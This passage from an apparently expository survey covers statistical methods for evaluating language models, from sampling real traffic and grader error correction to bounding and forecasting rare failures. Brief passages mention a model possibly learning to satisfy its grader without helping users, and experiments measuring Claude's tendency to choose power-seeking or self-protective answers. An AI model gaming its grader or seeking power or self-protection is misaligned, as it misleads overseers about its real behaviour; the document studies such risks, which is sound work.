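Quota matching also has drawbacks. It matches each axis separately, so the set could have the right share of students and the right share of bug fixes but no students fixing bugs. A category with less than a 300th of the traffic has a target below one and is left out unless that target is rounded up, so the set loses part of the long tail. The algorithm also does not select traces at random, so there are no known selection probabilities from which to calculate weights or an ordinary standard error.

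The distances also describe the 300 candidates, not the 129 tasks in the final benchmark. A language model voted five times on whether to keep each candidate, and people decided borderline cases. The rules excluded trivial edits, duplicates, requests that needed missing private files, and work that depended on services with a login. A second greedy stage was designed to preserve the mix, but tasks that depend on a company's internal systems can't have kept their original share. Even if the mix had been preserved, a category with 1% of the traffic would get about one of the 129 tasks.

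Each surviving task needed its original files and software. Agents restored what was recorded in the trace, inferred missing contents, and reran the logged commands to check that the results matched. The average match was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks still lack essential files, which could make a capable agent appear to fail.

### Duplicates

Removing duplicates makes a set more varied but changes what it estimates. Suppose a log has 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are "hello" and the other 900 are all different. Keeping one copy of each prompt reduces the share of greetings from 10% to 0.1%. If the model handles every greeting but only 80% of the other requests, its score falls from 82% to 80%, even though the model and the traffic are the same.

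If a prompt appears 100 times in the logs, a tester who wants the traffic average can grade one copy and give it a weight of 100. Because a model's answers vary, it is safer to sample several responses to any prompt with such a large weight.

When Li and colleagues introduced the hard-prompts category, they also capped the roughly 1,000 most frequent Arena prompts, mostly greetings, at 25 occurrences each, which removed 8.6% of the votes. The cap makes sense for a ranking meant to test ability, but the ranking no longer reflects the average visit.

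Deduplication may have little effect on results in practice. LMSYS found that about 9% of prompts in comparisons between Llama 3 70B and five rivals were duplicates. Removing them changed Llama 3's win rate by less than 0.6 percentage points against four of the rivals. The change against the fifth was 1.4 points, but only 307 comparisons with that model remained, too few for a difference of that size to be meaningful. Deduplication would matter more for two models that differed mainly on the repeated prompts.

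Similarity filters like WildBench's remove similar prompts as well as exact copies. They thin out popular kinds of request more than rare ones, because popular requests have more close matches. WildBench afterwards restored the balance between its 12 categories, but not within them.

### Several prompts from one user

Prompts from the same person tend to resemble one another, so ten of them carry less information than ten from different people. If every user contributes *m* prompts and the scores of two prompts from the same user have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

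1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

which statisticians call the *design effect*. Take 500 prompts from 50 users, ten each, with a correlation of 0.2. The factor is 2.8, so the set is only as informative as about 179 independent prompts. For a model with a 90% success rate, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 2.2 points. Messages from the same conversation raise the same problem, probably with a higher correlation.

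A uniform draw from a very large log usually includes few entries from any one person. LMSYS counted 749,205 votes on Chatbot Arena from 316,372 people. The average was 2.37 votes per person and the median was one, but the most active person cast 591. In a random draw of 500 votes, that person would appear less than once on average. But if all 591 votes concerned one topic with 2,000 votes, they would make up nearly 30% of a random sample from that topic, on average. Repeated votes from one person are therefore most likely to distort scores on narrow topics, which equal allocation across topics is supposed to improve.

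Keeping one prompt per user, much as WildBench keeps one conversation per device, would remove the dependence between prompts from the same user, but it would not estimate the average over all traffic. To estimate that average, a tester can keep all the prompts and calculate the standard error by resampling users. The tester draws users at random with replacement, includes all of each chosen user's prompts, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error.

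To see whether active voters were skewing the results, LMSYS averaged each person's votes first and then averaged across people. Llama 3 70B's win rate went from 54.1% to 54.3%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 61.9% to 62.1%. The test was fairly easy to pass because the typical voter for either model had voted only once.

### Grading open-ended answers

Responses to open-ended requests need a grader, usually another language model, whose biases can change the score considerably. Li and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B to answer Arena-Hard's questions in as much detail as possible, and its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the detailed answers scored 39.8 and the normal ones 41.7, so the advantage disappeared. As a grader, GPT-4 Turbo also ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher, and Anthropic's slightly lower, than human voters did. Combining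 its judgments with those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias.

WildBench gives its grader a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, such as whether an essay has the 1,200 words the user asked for. Two models drafted the checklists and people reviewed them. The checklists raised the correlation with human rankings from 0.905 to 0.925, a modest gain for the effort. An optional rule turns a narrow win into a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

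Shi and colleagues graded finished software on 11 qualities, from whether it runs to how clearly it presents information. Their grader agreed with the human reference 93.0% of the time on whether a quality deserved any points, about as often as human annotators did (92.9%). This check is coarse because it ignores the difference between partial and full marks. Total scores ranged from about 77% to 92% before revision, and these are percentages of the available points, not of tasks completed.

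### Privacy and release

Real prompts can identify the people who wrote them, and a published test can end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test. Lin and colleagues had WildBench's tasks withheld from the public WildChat dataset and released a separate validation set. Shi and colleagues removed identifying details from the traces they used, which came from people who had consented to research. They published their categories, distribution tables and selected prompts, but not the full set of traces. Outsiders can therefore check the distances against the published counts but can't verify the labels behind those counts.

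A builder who can't release any prompts can still publish each stratum's traffic share, sample size and score. Readers can then recompute the overall score using their own traffic shares. In the bank example, a competitor whose traffic is 20% pension transfers and 31% payments, but otherwise the same, would expect about 83% acceptable answers instead of 92%. This estimate assumes the two banks' customers ask similar questions within each topic, which the competitor could check by grading answers to a few dozen of its own prompts.

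## Estimating the rate of rare failures from a sample

The bank in the earlier example could estimate how often its chatbot failed from a few hundred prompts because about one answer in twelve was unacceptable. Serious failures are usually much rarer. A tester might grade thousands of answers without finding one that tells a diabetic to stop taking insulin. The tester then has to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

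### Zero failures in *n* prompts

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all traffic, and a tester draws *n* prompts at random and gets one response to each. If the draws are independent, the chance that every response is fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean result is therefore evidence against high values of *p*, which would almost certainly have produced a failure. By convention, testers rule out every value under which a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

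(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if *n* prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* with one failure, 6.3/*n* with two and 10.5/*n* with five.

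Doctors used the rule long before AI testers did. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 because surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them could still comply with 0.57% of similar requests, or one in 174. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the rule in reverse to calculate how rare a failure a sample can detect. With roughly 100,000 graded responses from each of five OpenAI models, a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in each model's sample.

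The bound is not a best guess, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as one out of caution can backfire in later calculations. A Bayesian analyst would instead start with a prior, a distribution describing which rates were plausible before the test, and update it with the results. But the choice of prior matters a lot when the data contain no failures. After 1,000 prompts with no failures, two priors statisticians commonly treat as neutral give average estimates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The article therefore recommends using any real information available, such as the failure rate of the previous model.

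*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up several upper bounds gives a total that is too pessimistic. Suppose ten topics each have a tenth of the traffic, and 100 prompts from each produce no failures. The upper bound on each topic's failure rate is about 3%, so the average of the ten bounds is also about 3%. But the 1,000 prompts together put the overall rate below 0.3%. The average is too pessimistic because all ten topics are very unlikely to be at their upper bounds at once.

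### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift somebody's view of whether a model is safe. The calculation compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate *p* and an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is usually one half. A clean result is less likely if the rate is elevated, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*

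Multiplying the odds that the rate is elevated by Λ gives the new odds. Kaur calls the largest shift that a test of a given size can produce its *evidential ceiling*. For shifts towards safety, a fixed set of prompts reaches this ceiling when nothing fails. To multiply the odds by a fraction *τ* or less, a tester needs

*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln *τ* / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

Kaur gives these sample sizes for *r* = 0.5, along with the size at which a model with the elevated rate would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time:

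| Elevated failure rate | Halve the odds | Cut the odds tenfold | Cut the odds a hundredfold | Less than 5% chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

How far the odds must shift depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, it should require evidence that cuts those odds a hundredfold. AdvBench has too few prompts for that, even at a failure rate of 1%, but it has enough for a tenfold cut.

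Finding a single failure can be evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates. In 520 prompts, a tester would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and about two or three at 0.5%, so finding only one favours the lower rate. But if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure raises the odds of the higher rate by 54%, while finding none lowers them by only 23%.

Suppose a model's failure rate is either elevated or acceptable, and the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. Finding no failures in 100,000 prompts can halve the odds that the rate is elevated only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below this boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The arithmetic is right, but the boundary depends on the number of prompts and the two rates being compared. Sheahan and Carroll estimated failure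 rates in production from about 200,000 conversations or more per model, and a sample of 200,000 would halve Kaur's boundary. If the acceptable rate were zero, halving the odds of an elevated rate of 1% would take 69 prompts instead of 138.

These calculations assume the trials are approximately independent. But benchmark writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Using the design effect from the earlier example of repeat users, Kaur shows that groups of 25 variants with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to about 29% of the nominal size. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent prompts, and a test with no failures would give an upper bound near 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation itself for a published bound.

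Several responses to the same prompt are not independent draws from the traffic either. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, so this figure is a share of prompts, and readers can't work out the share of responses.

Skilled red-teaming can make thousands of prompts unnecessary. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as a clean result on roughly 4,400 benchmark prompts, for a failure rate of 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are invented, and to learn the real figures, a developer would have to try the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable.

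### What the long tail changes

As with average quality, a long tail of topics doesn't make the overall failure rate harder to estimate from a uniform sample. If each outcome is either a pass or a failure, a randomly drawn prompt fails with probability *p*, and the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of prompts sampled. For a failure rate of 1% and a sample of 10,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, whether the traffic covers one topic or 5,000.

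For a rare failure, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures in the sample. A tester who wants a standard error of 10% of the true rate therefore needs about 100 failures. If the rate is one in 100,000, that takes about ten million prompts. The sample must be this large because the failure is rare, not because the topics are varied.

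Sampling each topic in proportion to its traffic makes the estimated failure rate slightly more precise, and the gain depends on how much failure rates differ between topics. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) repeats a textbook theorem that the variance is lower than under simple random sampling by Σ *W*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)²/*n*, where *W*ₕ is topic *h*'s share of the traffic, *p*ₕ is its failure rate, *p* is the overall failure rate and *n* is the sample size. The reduction is zero if all topics have the same failure rate and usually small when failures are rare.

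The bank lost little precision by sampling equal numbers of prompts from each of its five topics, but the loss can be large when there is a long tail. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance for this design. In the invented distribution, ten kinds of prompt each make up 5% of traffic and 5,000 others each make up 0.01%. If every kind has the same failure rate, the formula gives a standard error 11 times that of a proportional sample, because the ten common kinds make up half of the traffic but get only 0.2% of the sampled prompts.

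Single rare topics remain a problem even in a much larger uniform sample than the earlier ones. This table assumes 100,000 prompts and no failures within the topic:

| Topic's share of traffic | Expected prompts in the sample | 95% upper bound on the topic's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 26% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 95% |

A model could fail on a quarter of the prompts about some rare medicine and still show no failures in a sample of 100,000 prompts. Looking for the worst topics in the sample can also mislead. If 1,000 topics had 100 prompts each and all had a true failure rate of 1%, three or four of them would show five or more failures by chance.

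*Partial pooling* reduces such flukes by moving each topic's estimate towards the average. In a simple version, a topic with *x* failures in *n* prompts gets the estimate (*x* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), where the analyst fits *a* and *b* to the data from all topics. Suppose the average failure rate is 1%, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 198. A topic with five failures in 100 prompts then gets an estimate of 2.3% instead of 5%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) applies this kind of model to user ratings, with clusters of similar prompts as the topics.

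The same adjustment can hide a real problem. A topic where all five prompts failed would get an estimated failure rate of 3.4%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that smoothing across subdomains can add bias when data are scarce. Partial pooling works well for ranking topics, but a person should still read the failures in any topic where every prompt failed.

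### When some failures are much worse than others

An estimate of average harm becomes unstable when severity varies greatly. Suppose 1% of responses contain a mild error with a harm score of 1, and one in 100,000 contains dangerous advice with a score of 10,000. The average harm per response is 0.11, with 0.01 from the mild errors and 0.1 from the dangerous advice.

A sample of 10,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no dangerous advice. The measured average would then be about 0.01, which is 11 times too low. If the sample contained one dangerous response, the average would be about 1.01, which is nine times too high. A sample of this size would therefore usually give an average far from the true one, but it would estimate the share of responses with any error quite well.

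*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. It estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Because each image counts in proportion to its views, a few widely viewed images can dominate a day's estimate when violations are very rare. The software flags such days, and experts examine violating images that keep turning up. A chatbot developer could similarly report a separate failure rate for each level of severity, which would at least show when the rate for the worst level is based on one case or none.

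### Oversampling the risky part of the traffic

If a tester knows which part of the traffic contains the failures, oversampling that part can save a lot of work. Suppose 0.1% of the traffic is questions about drug interactions, and the model fails on 2% of them and on nothing else. The overall failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000.

A uniform sample of 100,000 prompts would contain two failures on average, so the estimated failure rate would have a relative error of about 70%, and there would be a 14% chance of finding no failures. A sample of 10,000 prompts from the drug-interaction stratum would contain about 200 failures. Multiplying the stratum's failure rate by its 0.1% share of traffic, as sampling weights do, estimates the same overall rate with a relative error of about 7%, using a tenth as many prompts.

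But the tester doesn't know in advance that the rest of the traffic is safe. If the tester samples the remaining 90,000 prompts from it and finds no failures, the rule of three says the failure rate there could still be 3.3 in 100,000, which is higher than the estimated contribution from drug interactions. The overall rate could then be about 5.3 in 100,000. A uniform sample of 100,000 with two failures would have an upper bound of 6.3 in 100,000, so oversampling has barely lowered the upper bound, though it gives a much more precise estimate of how much of the risk comes from drug interactions.

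Optimal allocation formulas don't remove this difficulty. Under Neyman allocation, each stratum gets test prompts in proportion to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its outcomes. If the rest of the traffic never fails, its standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns all the test prompts to drug interactions. If the rest fails once in 100,000 prompts, the formula assigns 96% of the test prompts to the rest. A pilot test of a few thousand prompts can't distinguish these two cases. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found a milder version of this problem on an image-recognition dataset, where Neyman allocation gave too few labels to a stratum with considerable variability.

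Testers can also oversample without fixed strata by giving each prompt a risk score and sampling high-scoring prompts with higher probability. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that the ideal scheme would sample only failing cases, which is impossible without knowing the labels in advance. In practice, a model that predicts which cases are risky can provide the score.

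At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues sample content with a probability that increases with its views and risk score. They add a small constant to the score so that everything has some chance of selection, then divide by the selection probability when they calculate the rate. For three types of violation, the resulting samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples selected by views alone. The company keeps its absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't check how rare the violations were.

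Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making selection proportional to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was under proportional selection. With the fourth power, the sample rarely includes a low-scoring violation, but when it does, that violation has an enormous weight.

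Another simulation used a less accurate score with the same labels. The estimates were still right on average, but the interval widened by as much as 63%. Being right on average may not help much when failures are very rare. If the score misses a whole kind of failure, most samples will contain no examples of it and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional sample will give one that is far too high.

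### When the grader makes mistakes

So far, the calculations have assumed that the grader is always right. Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes: its *sensitivity*, the share of real failures it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of good responses it flags. With a true failure rate *θ*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the measured rate is

*sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

If the true rate is again 2 in 100,000, a million responses would contain 20 failures. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only one good response in 10,000 would flag 18 of those failures and about 100 good responses. The measured rate would be 11.8 in 100,000, about six times too high, and 85% of the flags would be false.

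Low sensitivity can't cause such a large overestimate, because it only reduces the number of real failures detected, whereas false alarms come from the far more numerous good responses. Dobi and colleagues therefore adjust their grader's instructions to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity acceptable. Automated grading also raises the practical limit on sample size. Their system labels more than a million items a day, and with a million prompts, Kaur's boundary would fall to 1.4 in a million. But a grader with one false alarm per 10,000 responses would produce about 100 false flags in that sample, compared with one or two real failures.

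If the tester knows both error rates, solving the equation above for *θ* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*θ* = (measured rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model graders. The tester estimates *s* and *f* from responses that people have also labelled. Since those estimates are uncertain too, Lee and colleagues include them in the confidence interval. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

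[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

where *m* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of graded responses, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of good and bad responses that people labelled.

At low failure rates, the second term is the problem. Suppose the tester grades a million responses and has people label 250,000 good ones and 100 bad ones. The standard error of the corrected rate would be about 2.5 in 100,000, which is larger than the true rate. If the tester estimated the false-alarm rate as 1.2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the corrected rate would be negative.

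*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language-model grader to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. On the film dataset, only three labelled items were outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The grader's error rate ranged from 2.3% for films to 21.8% for Amazon products.

That variation matters because the correction assumes that *s* and *f* are the same in the labelled set as in the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the two sets differ, provided that their assumptions about the grader's errors hold. The correction still works if the traffic has fewer failures than the labelled set, but not if its responses are also harder to judge. Dobi and colleagues draw the items for human checking from the same random sample as the rest, so they don't rely on a labelled set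 chosen for convenience.

For very rare failures, it is usually better to have a person read every flagged response. In the example with a million responses, the person would read 118 and find 18 real failures. Dividing 18 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 20 failures, or 2 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 24%. This requires far less human work than labelling 250,000 good responses, and the tester doesn't need to know the false-alarm rate. The tester still needs to know the sensitivity, and has to measure it on known failures because the 999,882 unflagged responses would contain only about two.

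A grader that misses most failures causes the opposite problem. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's food-ordering chatbot. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in a test set, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. A language model in the same system had often described such defects in its notes, but the check counted only crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules. When a check flags nothing, the correction can't recover the true rate.

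The rule of three also needs adjusting when the grader misses failures. If a grader with sensitivity *s* and no false alarms flags none of *n* responses, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(*sn*). For a grader that catches 22% of failures, the bound is nearly 14/*n*, and for one that catches none, there is no bound. A developer can estimate *s* by mixing known failures into the responses and counting how many the grader flags.

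### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how these problems affect published figures. The company estimated how often users showed signs of three mental-health concerns, and how much an update to GPT-5 reduced the share of responses that fell short of its guidelines:

| Concern | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in inadequate responses in production | Inadequate responses on a hard test, before and after |
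|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 73% to 8% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 23% to 9% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 50% to 3% |

The shares in the second and third columns describe rare inputs, not failures. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% is 250,000 messages.

OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change such low figures a lot, and that it has to accept some false alarms from its system to catch enough real cases. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even if such a test were right for 99% of both sick and healthy people, only about 1% of the people it flagged would have the disease.

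The post gives no error rates for the detection system, so readers can't correct its estimates. If 0.01% were the raw share of messages flagged for psychosis or mania, the true rate would be 0.02% if the system caught half of the real cases and had no false alarms. It would be about 0.001% if the system caught 90% of real cases but wrongly flagged 0.009% of other messages. These rates differ by a factor of 18, even though both systems would classify more than 99.99% of ordinary messages correctly.

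The hard test can't supply the missing failure rate either. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it says that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying 250,000 messages a day by 8% therefore does not show that ChatGPT responds badly to 20,000 messages a day about psychosis or mania.

The production figures are relative, so the percentage fall is still right if the grader misses the same share of bad responses before and after an update. False alarms, however, make the fall look smaller. If a grader caught every bad response but wrongly flagged 3% of good ones, a real drop from 10% to 2% would look like a fall of 61% instead of 80%. The figures could also overstate the improvement, because the company used the same guidelines to train the model and to measure it, and the model may have learned to satisfy the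 grader in ways that don't help users.

Correcting for a grader's errors requires deciding which responses were really bad. Human labels don't fully settle this, because experts often disagree on these subjects. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

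## Forecasting failures too rare for the sample to contain

If a model passes all *n* prompts in a test, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3/*n*. The bound is the same whether the model came close to failing on fifty of those prompts or on none. Several research groups have tried to use near misses to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test.

### Near misses

Suppose a tester asks a model two questions about medicines, 100 times each, and all 200 answers are safe. The model might still recommend a fatal dose once in a billion answers to the first question and once in a thousand answers to the second. The test finds no failures for either question, even though the second has an elicitation probability a million times higher.

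A developer can measure the probability of a particular bad answer without seeing the model give it. The developer runs the model on the question followed by the bad answer, then multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the answer. If the answer had four tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model would give exactly that answer about 0.04% of the time.

Jones and colleagues measure an elicitation probability for every test prompt, look at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows, and extrapolate to a much larger deployment. A town that has never flooded can estimate its flood risk in a similar way, from how high the river rose each year.

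### The straight-line forecast

They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

The inner part, −ln *p*, is zero when failure is certain and grows as failure becomes less likely. The score therefore rises with *p*, from −2.63 when *p* is one in a million to 0.37 when *p* is one half.

They then take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of test prompts that score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score goes with a share of 0.1% and the tenth-highest with 1%. An ordinary least-squares fit gives a straight line:

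ln(share of prompts scoring above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they set the share to 1/*n*, solve for the score and convert it back:

*ψ*ₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p*ₙ = exp(−exp(−*ψ*ₙ))

On this line, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% of at least one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, and the forecast repeats that step:

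| Share of prompts | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Test |
| Top 0.1% | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Test |
| Top 0.01% | 6.1 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly show no failures here, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail about once in 60 attempts. If the line holds through the highest failure rates, the overall failure rate is about 1.3 in a million. More than nine-tenths of those failures would come from the 0.1% of prompts most likely to fail, and a sample of 1,000 contains only about one such prompt on average.

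Even a perfect line would not predict the worst prompt's elicitation probability exactly, because the worst of 100,000 random prompts varies from draw to draw. In this example, that probability would fall between 0.7% and 9% in nine out of ten draws.

Errors in the line matter more. If the top 0.1% of prompts started at a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the top 0.001% would drop from 0.017 to 0.003. If it started at 3 in 10,000, the forecast would rise to 0.06. The forecasts differ more as the line is extended further. The original line predicts that a prompt that fails half the time will turn up about once in 2.4 billion prompts. With the lower starting rate, the prediction is once in 4 trillion, and with the higher one, once in 40 million.

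Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the draws came from. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues use an analogy to explain why the scores should be of the Gumbel type. A model's errors fall along a similar line when developers train it with more computing power, and picking the worst of more and more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. This is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line will hold. If no prompt could push the elicitation probability above 1%, for example, the line would eventually overshoot.

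### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted lines to test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting forecasts with simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts on the same substance. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

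As a baseline they used a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors in this table are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst prompt, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
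| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad response (aggregate risk), average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Its average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal forecast barely improved, presumably because extra prompts mostly add detail to the middle of the distribution, which is little help in predicting the tail.

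An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large for a method whose forecasts are usually within one. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside that range must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. They would still matter to a developer who needs to know whether the risk is one in a billion or one in a million.

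For safety, underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it, so the straight line's 34% rate of underestimates counts in its favour. It also shows a bias towards forecasting too high, because a well-centred forecast would be too low half the time.

Most of these results concern one fixed sentence per substance. Scoring a fixed sentence takes little compute, but a model could have a tiny probability of producing it and a much higher probability of giving the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counting those that contained a key term. For deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, the forecast for the worst prompt was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the worst test prompt failed less than half the time but the worst deployment prompt failed more than half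 the time, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases. That figure excludes cases where the risk stayed low, so it doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms.

Another experiment was closer to ordinary use. A model wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each set, the researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or self-protective answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, neither method was clearly better.

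These experiments support the method for machine-written prompts and for models from 2024, which developers have since replaced several times. The researchers used no logged prompts and did not test what happens when deployment prompts differ from test prompts. When they forecast the worst prompt, their deployments were at most 900 times as large as the test sets. They expect longer extrapolations to work too, but going from 90,000 prompts to the 2.5 billion that ChatGPT receives in a day would be a further increase of roughly 28,000-fold.

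### Importance sampling for rare outputs

The fixed sentences were a shortcut, because sampling enough responses to measure a small elicitation probability takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the compute needed with importance sampling, which applies the principle of oversampling a risky stratum to the responses to a single prompt.

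They draw responses from a second model, the *proposal model*, which shows the unwanted behaviour much more often than the model under test. They then weight each response by how much less likely the tested model was to write it:

estimate = (1/*k*) Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of responses, *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of response *x*ᵢ under the tested model, *q*(*x*ᵢ) is its probability under the proposal model, and *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the grader labels the response bad and 0 otherwise.

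Suppose the tested model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 responses and the proposal model fails half the time. If we sample 500 responses from the tested model, there is a 95% chance that none of them are failures. The same number from the proposal model contains about 250 failures, each with a weight of around 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. The estimate is right on average only if the proposal model can produce every bad response that the tested model can. It is precise only if the weights don't vary too much, so the researchers choose a proposal model that stays close to the tested one.

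On 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, the method matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, and the reduction in responses was largest where the behaviour was rarest. The comparison left out prompts for which 10,000 plain samples contained no failure, so the smallest estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, remain unchecked.

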